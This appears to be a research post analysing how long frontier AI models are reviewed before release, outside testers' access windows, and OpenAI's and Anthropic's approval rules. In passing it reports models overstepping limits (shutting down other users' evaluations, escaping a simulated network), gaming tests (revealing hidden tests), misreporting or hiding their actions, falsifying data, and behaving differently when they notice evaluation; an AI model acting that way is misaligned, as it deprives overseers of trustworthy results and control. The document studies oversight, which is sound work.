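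A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished models. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Outsiders could not check this, because they had neither version's weights.

The report is decent evidence that some testers had too little time, since eight people with knowledge of the matter are hard to dismiss, even though they may have been unhappier than their colleagues. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI spends less time reviewing more dangerous models, because it compares two models released about two years apart, and OpenAI's methods, staff and competitors all changed in between.

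### Claude Mythos Preview: one day, 42 days or 105

Anthropic published more precise dates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic had previously let employees use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable made the company worry that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to examine a model before widespread internal use.

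During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and interpretability (what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from employees and checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of consistent hidden goals, though the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation, and the model became available to employees on 24 February 2026.

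If each assessment had taken the whole day, running them one after another would have taken about twelve days. A review can therefore get much shorter in calendar time while the amount of testing stays the same.

This 24-hour review was still too short to reveal the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, once employees were using the model. When one employee asked an early version to stop a single evaluation, the model shut down similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It concluded that the time limit had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures and that they had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks. It still considered the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

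On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would give the model only to selected partners. The company did a great deal of review in those 42 days by monitoring how the model behaved with employees. It also trained the model during this time, changing its methods several times after seeing what went wrong. Counting all 42 days would therefore overstate the length of the review, but counting only the 24 hours would leave out most of it.

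The public waited longer. The system card for Claude Fable 5, the first version for general use, came out on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. One could accurately say this review lasted a day, six weeks or three and a half months.

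Anthropic required a one-day wait before internal use of Mythos Preview, citing the model's capability. Earlier Claude models had no set waiting period. This gives some support to the claim that riskier models get more scrutiny, but it is a single change at one company, and Anthropic's own account is the only source for it. An outsider who looked only at release dates would have missed the change.

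Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. They recommend relying more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. If developers follow this advice, more of the review will happen after an outsider stops measuring it, so a thorough developer could look hasty.

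### When a shorter review is not a weaker one

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods, in a passage quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A much shorter review is worth questioning, but the developer may have good reasons for it.

Automation can make a review more thorough without making it much longer, and it works well when a test consists of many separate attempts. In Anthropic's standard audit, one AI model puts another through 2,300 simulated situations and a third model scores the results. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,300 sessions is 1 − 0.9999²³⁰⁰, or about 21%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions. A human team would need months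 to run that many, but a developer with enough computers could run them at the same time and add very little time to the review.

Extra sessions help only if the simulation can provoke the behaviour. Anthropic found it hard to imitate long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, and those sessions are where Mythos Preview behaved worst. Some tests also take a long time whatever the budget, because running more attempts at once doesn't show what a model does on its second day. GPT-6 Astra's first successful browser attack took 29 hours, so a 24-hour test would have missed it.

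A developer may also save time by reusing evidence from an earlier model or checkpoint. Anthropic ran its slower biology tests, including trials in which people worked on problems with the model's help, on an early version of Mythos Preview. It then compared that version with later ones on faster automated tests and judged their relevant abilities to be comparable. Reusing evidence this way is sensible for knowledge and skill, but less safe for behaviour. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally hid what they had done, while Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version. If behaviour can improve that much within a single training run, it can presumably also get worse.

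Tests during training can also shorten the review that follows. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behavior during training. In about 0.05% of training tasks, the model tried to get around limits on its network access, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. An outsider who measures the review from the final checkpoint misses this earlier work. But developers don't always know how to act on early warnings. Anthropic noticed some loosely similar shortcuts in training before it deployed the model internally, but could not tell how they would carry over to real use.

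A cut in review time is least worrying if the developer still ran all the earlier tests, used a version close to the released one, and allowed time for problems that appear slowly. Outsiders can check part of this by comparing the tests in successive system cards. The 2025 report's point about dropped fine-tuning tests therefore seems stronger than its point about the number of days.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

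OpenAI's review of GPT-6 Astra has a clear end, but it is unclear when it began. The company warned on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused some internal work on it. It confirmed the tier on 1 September and released the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September.

The public warning came 27 days before release, and the confirmed tier came two days before. An outsider who found only the September announcements might think that OpenAI had released its most dangerous model after a two-day review. The 27-day figure also leaves out the tests that led to the warning. OpenAI paused internal work that was already under way, so some of its staff were using the model before 7 August. The start date of that work is not public.

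The extra evaluations and safeguard tests that OpenAI ran in those 27 days count as review. The company also tightened security around the model, which may have taken some of the time. No published schedule shows how many days went to testing and how many to security, and some of the work probably overlapped.

Astra's review is counted as 27 days and Mythos Preview's as 42, but the two counts start at different points. Anthropic's starts when employees got the model, and OpenAI's starts when the company made a worrying test result public. Without the date OpenAI's staff first used Astra, the comparison doesn't show which company was more careful. If they had been using it for three weeks before the result became public, a count from first internal use would be 48 days, longer than Anthropic's. If they had been using it for one week, the count would be 34 days, shorter than Anthropic's.

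The August announcement is still useful because it publicly committed OpenAI to a starting date before the outcome was known, so the company could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. Few releases have had a starting date fixed this way.

### Waiting for other reasons

Developers can delay a release for reasons that have little to do with examining the model. Suppose one developer tests a model for 20 days, spends 25 improving its computer security and waits another 15 for a convenient launch date, while a second tests its model for 40 days and releases it at once. Outsiders see a 60-day gap for the first and a 40-day gap for the second, although the second spent twice as long testing.

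Several delays in 2026 had causes other than model review. Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay, and adds that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This safety work was probably valuable, but nobody can review a model that does not exist yet. The US government also delayed a release of Claude Fable by imposing export controls, according to AI Futures Notes, so the length of that delay does not show how closely Anthropic examined the model.

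Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it started trading on the stock exchange, but the dates would look the same if the reviews had simply finished then. The commentary's point about the pre-training delay is stronger. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will know the new one, so nobody else can confirm how long the pause was. The commentary does give some weight to Anthropic's filing for its share listing, because a false statement there carries legal risk. The filing mentioned a delay of more than a month, so some delay probably did happen.

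Only some of the time spent on safeguards counts as review. Building a filter that blocks dangerous requests isn't part of a review, but attacking the filter to see whether it holds is. Developers usually alternate between the two, fixing what each round of attacks finds. OpenAI writes that its new requirements, which include stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, slow its releases down, but an outsider can't tell from this how many of the extra days went on review.

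When a developer publishes no internal dates, the gap between two releases limits the length of the second review only if the company started that review after the first release. In that case, a company that released one model on 1 March and the next on 1 May spent at most 61 days on the second review. But reviews can overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol 19 days after GPT-6 Astra and could have been testing both since the summer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, so treating the gap as a limit would imply that one of the reviews took no time.

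If a developer handles one model at a time, the gap between releases is an upper limit on how long the review took, but usually a loose one, because the gap also includes training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI might have reviewed it for ten of those days or for sixty. Unreleased models also make the gap harder to interpret, and OpenAI shelved one, GPT-6.1 Astra, between the two. A series of short gaps can at most raise a suspicion. If a company releases increasingly dangerous models at shorter intervals, either its reviews are overlapping more, it has found faster ways to test, or it is testing less.

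### Deadlines and minimum waits

The length of a review can reflect a deadline as well as how closely the reviewers looked. The best evidence comes from medicine, where a 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that decisions bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market.

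The study can't prove that haste caused the safety problems. The FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random, and difficult cases may both take longer and turn out to be more dangerous. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates were imprecise, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. The bunching of reviews before deadlines matters more here than the safety finding, because if many reviews end just before a deadline, their length mostly reflects when the deadline fell. Two drugs with nearly identical review times may have needed very different amounts of work, and the review of the one that needed more will have been cut short.

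AI developers mostly face launch dates rather than legal deadlines, but a launch date can have the same effect. If a company fixes the date before testing starts, the riskier of two models gets no extra days. An outsider would then see no relation between a model's risk and the length of its review, and might wrongly conclude that the testers treated both models alike, when they may have worked far harder on the riskier one.

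The waiting periods that Amodei and others proposed in late 2026 set a minimum length instead of a maximum. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build better ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe the wait as starting after training. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI improves AI, and developers don't have to spend it testing. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic exempts its own alignment, security and safety work and decides what counts as such work.

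Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but wants the public to have the model during the wait. He proposes that nobody be allowed to use a model to build its successor until it has been public for at least 90 days. Much of what people learned about the model would then come after its release, so measuring the review only up to release would leave it out.

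A minimum also makes review lengths more alike. Suppose a law required 60 days for every leading model, and developers would otherwise have spent 15 days on the safest and 50 on the most dangerous. Both reviews would now take 60 days. The safer model would probably get more attention than before, but outsiders could no longer tell from the dates which one had worried its developer more.

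## How much time outside testers get

Outsiders can sometimes find out a model's access window, which is how long a government institute or a nonprofit had the model before its release. These dates are easier to trust than those of a company's own review, because two organisations know them and either can publish them. If developers review riskier models more closely, those models should have longer access windows.

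The developer decides how long outside testers get, though. Testers can turn down an offer that is too short to be useful, but they can't insist on more time. Even government testing in Britain is voluntary for the companies, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement but declined to rule out legislation.

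### The windows on record

miclchen's blog post collects published access windows for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it, and a person made spot checks and corrections. The author asks anyone who needs verified information to go back to the original sources, and with reason. The post credits "Stein et al." with a sentence saying that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same sentence appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, whose paper has no author called Stein. The figure may still be right, since they took it from Anthropic's system card. But they also write elsewhere in the paper that the testers had one week.

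All rows up to GPT-5.5 come from the post, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, so those rows are only as reliable as its quotations. The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from METR's (2026) report on Sol and OpenAI's system card for Astra. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column counts the weekdays in each window and ignores holidays.

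| Year | Model | Outside tester | Access window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | about a week | 5 |
| 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 or 15 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | under a week | 5 at most |
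| 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | not stated | |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | not stated | |
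| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | three days | 3 at most |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI | not stated | |

The post ends with GPT-5.5, so its lack of entries for Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 is not evidence that their developers withheld the figures.

A fair comparison needs the same tester and the same developer, because METR and UK AISI do different work and OpenAI and Anthropic run different schedules. METR had 7 days to test OpenAI's GPT-4.5, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is roughly what we would expect if riskier models got more time. METR concluded that Codex-Max was a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the two dangers it studied, automated AI research and models that spread on their own, so less time was reasonable. METR reached that view only after testing, but OpenAI probably had a good idea beforehand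 that the model was a modest step.

UK AISI had under a week to test the first of three Anthropic models, 8 days for the second, and 3 working days for the newest, which was the least time of the three. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice". With only three releases, one rushed launch is enough to produce this pattern.

GPT-6 Astra is the most worrying entry. It is the only model in the table that its developer rated Critical. OpenAI published the testing window for only one of its four testers, and that window is among the shortest. The other three may have had much longer. OpenAI said in August that it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations, and some of them could have started soon afterwards.

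The time outside testers get can be counted in different ways. For o3, OpenAI wrote that METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken three weeks. For GPT-5, METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The testing took about three weeks, and the release came four weeks after METR first got access.

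Testing time is even harder to compare for older models. OpenAI's red teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on 13 May, so they had only about two and a half months before release. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch but did not state how long they had the model. Comparing those seven months with Astra's three days would have the same problem as the press comparison of GPT-4 and o3.

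### Twenty business days

Two documents give a figure to compare these windows with, at least 20 business days. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice calls this appropriate for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes it as often necessary to complete all the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new.

AEF-1 would let a developer give less time to a small update. The Code makes no such exception in that passage, though its word "most" leaves room for some. Charnock and colleagues sometimes write that the Code requires 20 days, which is stronger than its actual word, "appropriate". They accept that people will disagree about how to read the Code.

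None of the stated windows in the table reaches 20 weekdays. GPT-5 comes closest, because the four weeks between METR's first access and the release contain exactly 20 weekdays, but it is unclear whether METR still had access in the last few days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Their January 2026 survey covers only what companies and evaluators had published.

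With one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try standard ways of getting around a model's safeguards and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A model may then fail a test only because the testers had no time to set it up properly, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

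A longer testing window also has drawbacks. The developer needs staff to support the testers, the extra time may delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

Like the proposed waiting periods, both benchmarks set a minimum, so they don't help much in judging whether testing time increases with risk. They are more useful for judging whether a particular review was long enough. Three working days is 15% of 20, and it would take a good argument to show that Opus 4.6 needed so little time.

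### What a day of access is worth

One day with a model can be more useful to testers than a week with less access. Charnock and colleagues, who want testers to have more access when the stakes are higher, sort access into three levels, each adding to the one below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Querying several checkpoints, with and without safety training and filters; reading the model's reasoning | Retraining the model on the testers' own data; seeing the probability of each possible next word; seeing how filters respond | Inspecting and changing the model's internal workings; full access to the filters |
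| Information | System prompt, broad description of training topics, list of safeguards and how well they perform, statements about the company's own tests | Detailed description of how the company ran those tests; tool configurations and settings | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

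Testing time barely changes from one level to the next. A developer that followed the scheme could give a harmless update and a dangerous new model the same 20 days, and apply all the extra scrutiny through deeper access. An outsider who had only the dates would conclude that the developer treated the two models alike. Judged by time alone, nearly every release in the table of windows falls short of Level 1.

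The three kinds of access also depend on each other. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find by querying a model, even for testers who have seen all its training data. Testers with deep access need more days to use it, but good documentation can partly make up for a short testing period because testers spend less time working out how the system behaves.

In 2025 UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had versions of the models that do not refuse harmful requests and could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two more in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI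 fixed them within one business day. Burges Salmon's summary attributes these results to the depth of access and the long working relationship, neither of which can be measured by counting days of testing.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms what it calls grey-box access. Unlike ordinary customers, the firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request and adjust their next attempt. None found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a significant jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This access is deeper than Level 1, which is consistent with closer review of riskier releases, since OpenAI rated the model Critical. OpenAI did not state how long the firms had or what they would have found with less access, so the result mostly shows that OpenAI took safeguard testing seriously for this model.

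Cheating by the model limited METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and extra days would have done little to fix that. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it packed code into its intermediate answers to reveal a task's hidden tests.

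METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. If it had run the same tasks for another month, it would have seen more cheating and still had to choose how to count it.

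METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Because the conclusion depended heavily on information from the company under review, it is reasonable to ask how independent it is.

### How many testers, and which version

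The table shows how long each tester had but not how many people took part, so a longer window doesn't necessarily mean more testing. Twenty people testing for three working days put in 60 person-days, while two people testing for three weeks put in 30. During GPT-5's review, Microsoft's red team used more than 70 experts over several weeks. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its testing was less independent than a smaller outside team's would have been.

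A government tester's funding gives a rough idea of how much it can do in a week. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure may cover several years, so the two aren't directly comparable, but The Star describes the British institute as larger and better funded. The two institutes therefore probably can't do the same amount of testing in a week.

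The version testers receive matters too. A developer could hand over an early checkpoint 40 days before release, train the model for another 30 days, and report a 40-day window. Another could hand over the finished model 8 days before release. The first window is five times as long, but the second group of testers spent all of its time on the model that people will use. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for its 7 days of testing, and the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of Astra.

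Testers also differ in what they may tell the public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. It published its own post on Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the release. Outsiders learn more from a five-day test with a public report than from a 20-day test that the developer summarizes in a paragraph.

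### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people they work for. It received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment. It thought it would need further experiments and expected them to take significant time to develop, according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes.

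The 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release are an upper limit on Apollo's testing time, which Apollo has indicated was shorter. It is hard to know what to enter for this case in a table of testing windows. Zero days would wrongly suggest that Anthropic shut Apollo out, while 12 days would give Anthropic credit for a test that never reached a conclusion.

Apollo's later work on GPT-6 Astra suggests why testers sometimes need new experiments. Apollo had the model for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, where the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra never falsified them. Apollo therefore ran this one task at least 30,000 times in three days, more than many testers would manage in a month.

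At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of the samples, and at the next setting down it did so in 41.1%. Models may behave differently when they notice a test, so despite the many runs, Apollo thought the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about whether Astra was well behaved. It gave the limited testing window as part of the reason. Apollo would have needed someone to build a task that the model took for real work, because more runs of the same task would not have helped.

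Access to earlier models also matters. Apollo had never been able to read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it could not check whether Astra was more aware of tests than Sol. It instead compared Astra with GPT-5.5, which mentioned being evaluated in 27.7% of samples at the same setting.

UK AISI also ran short of time. It built a new test for Astra in which the model worked on a simulated hacking exercise and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the simulation in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. But Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI released Astra, UK AISI was still running experiments to find out how much this affected the model's behaviour.

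The two cases suggest that outside testers should get more time as models become more aware of being tested, since it takes longer to build tests a model doesn't recognize. That awareness seems to be rising, at least in Apollo's figures. If testing windows stay at a few days, the same testers will be able to tell the public less about each new generation of models.

### Scrutiny between releases

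METR does a growing share of its work outside any access window and takes no payment from developers for this work. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 METR model evaluation reports as of 20 November 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developers and three, all on Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, with no company involvement. None covered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or Claude Opus 5.

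The list could give the impression that METR tested the less dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol and skipped the more dangerous Astra. There is an innocent explanation for Opus 5, since Anthropic considers it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already public. The list gives no reason for the others. OpenAI had several other outside testers for Astra, and METR may have decided its staff could learn more elsewhere.

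METR has argued for working outside the traditional test before release. In its report on Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour oddly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. Telling whether a model is better behaved or just hiding its misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and METR considers it impossible in a traditional pre-release test.

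Instead of testing a model, outsiders can review the company's own argument that its models are safe. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. METR (2026) examined the report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately undermines the work it is given, known as sabotage. Anthropic published that report on 11 February, six days after releasing the model, and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR published its review of both versions on 12 March, 35 days after the release. The review was more detailed than the testing by UK AISI, which had access to the model for 3 working days before the release. An outsider who looked only at access windows would miss METR's review.

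These reviews can be critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though this does not mean METR found the risk to be high. METR later produced an updated review but recommends that readers use the original, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026).

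The February review appeared on 8 May. By then Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to selected partners. Reviewing reports gives reviewers time to think, but its main weakness is that the company may have moved on to a more dangerous model before they finish. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, publishing one review in October and the other in November.

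A second alternative is to test the company's defences. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October, METR reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Each exercise lasted as long as METR's longest access window in the table, and protects against harm from models that have no release date.

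METR is also trying to make such work regular. It ran one round of risk assessments in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. It wants developers to provide evidence on what their internal incidents show about how models behave, whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In May 2026 it produced a pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on a questionnaire to developers. OpenAI updated some of its answers when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so METR already knew a good deal about the company when that test began. Testers can therefore draw on months of earlier work even when the testing window is short.

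Outside scrutiny can be hard to assign to a single release. A review of a risk report covers every model in the report, and a weakness in a company's monitoring affects all the agents the company monitors. Crediting this work to one model overstates how much scrutiny that model got, but leaving it out understates how much the company got.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. OpenAI later agreed to let Apollo and three other organisations see training data. That could be a large change, because when Charnock and colleagues surveyed published practice in January, no leading company appeared to have told outside evaluators more about its training data than Level 1 calls for.

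It is too early to say how well it works. Mowshowitz says in the title of his post on the agreement that OpenAI "somewhat" embeds good evaluators. METR's October and November reviews at Anthropic continue a practice that began with a 2025 pilot, so they don't show that the September pledge changed anything. METR had also started its second round of risk assessments before either company made its promise.

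If the pledges hold, the access window will become a poor measure of outside scrutiny, because evaluators who are always there have no fixed period with a particular model. They may see early checkpoints that a visiting tester never would, and notice a change between two versions because they know both. They may also spend a month on something unrelated to the next release. Outsiders would learn more by asking how many people each organisation has inside, which models they can use before employees do, and how often they publish.

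Developers could still truthfully report long access periods for embedded evaluators. For example, if Apollo's staff spent October studying one weakness in three of OpenAI's models, OpenAI could list the same month of outside access in all three system cards.

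## Who must approve a release

Sign-off rules are easier to study than review times, because developers publish them in advance and each rule covers many releases. If riskier models get closer review, a dangerous model should need more approvals than a harmless one, or approvals from people who gain less from a launch. But under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the same people approve models at almost every risk tier, and greater danger mainly changes what evidence they receive and how early safeguards must be ready.

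### OpenAI: one person decides at every tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) leaves the final decision on a deployment to the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and can reappoint them. The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

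According to OpenAI (2025), a board committee created in May 2024 oversees major model releases. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as its chair. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI doesn't need the Board's consent before a launch, so if the Board objects afterward, it can only withdraw a model people are already using.

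Higher tiers require more paperwork. Before any deployment under the framework, staff run a set of automated tests and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. A High model also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the information. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards, so the second High model may need much less new work than the first.

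The tier also affects when safeguards must be in place. A model rated High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external release. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

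Some releases need no approval under the framework. It covers a new or updated deployment only if the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't deal with. The advisory group settles unclear cases. For example, OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 models kept the original safeguards, so it could have fallen outside the framework. The biggest difference in sign-off may therefore be between releases the framework covers and those it doesn't, and outsiders rarely learn whether it covered a small update.

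OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, refers back to the same approval rules. For EU purposes, it adds one overseer, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The board's role does not depend on whether a model is High or Critical, so it does not make approval stricter for more dangerous models either. The framework also covers much smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework*. It applies to single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* applies to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

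### Anthropic: two approvals, occasionally four

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, ties approval to a Risk Report on the company's models, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any plans that depend on it. They share their decision with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

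The Board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. The extra approvals therefore depend on Anthropic's reasoning, whatever the tier. A moderately dangerous model could need four approvals because of this argument, while a far more dangerous model with strong safeguards needs two.

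This rule makes sense because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in accepting the argument. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer, but it doesn't need an extra approver.

Linking approval to a periodic report makes individual releases hard to score. If a company publishes reports in February and August and releases models in April and June, an outsider who counts only report approvals would record none for either model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions between reports, but the public doesn't normally see those approvals.

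Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Employees may have been using the model for weeks before outsiders can read the explanation.

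### What outside reviewers can stop

OpenAI's framework makes outside review optional. The company works with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which it considers along with other evidence.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. A heavily redacted report on a model below the threshold therefore doesn't require an outside review, though the Trust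 can request one.

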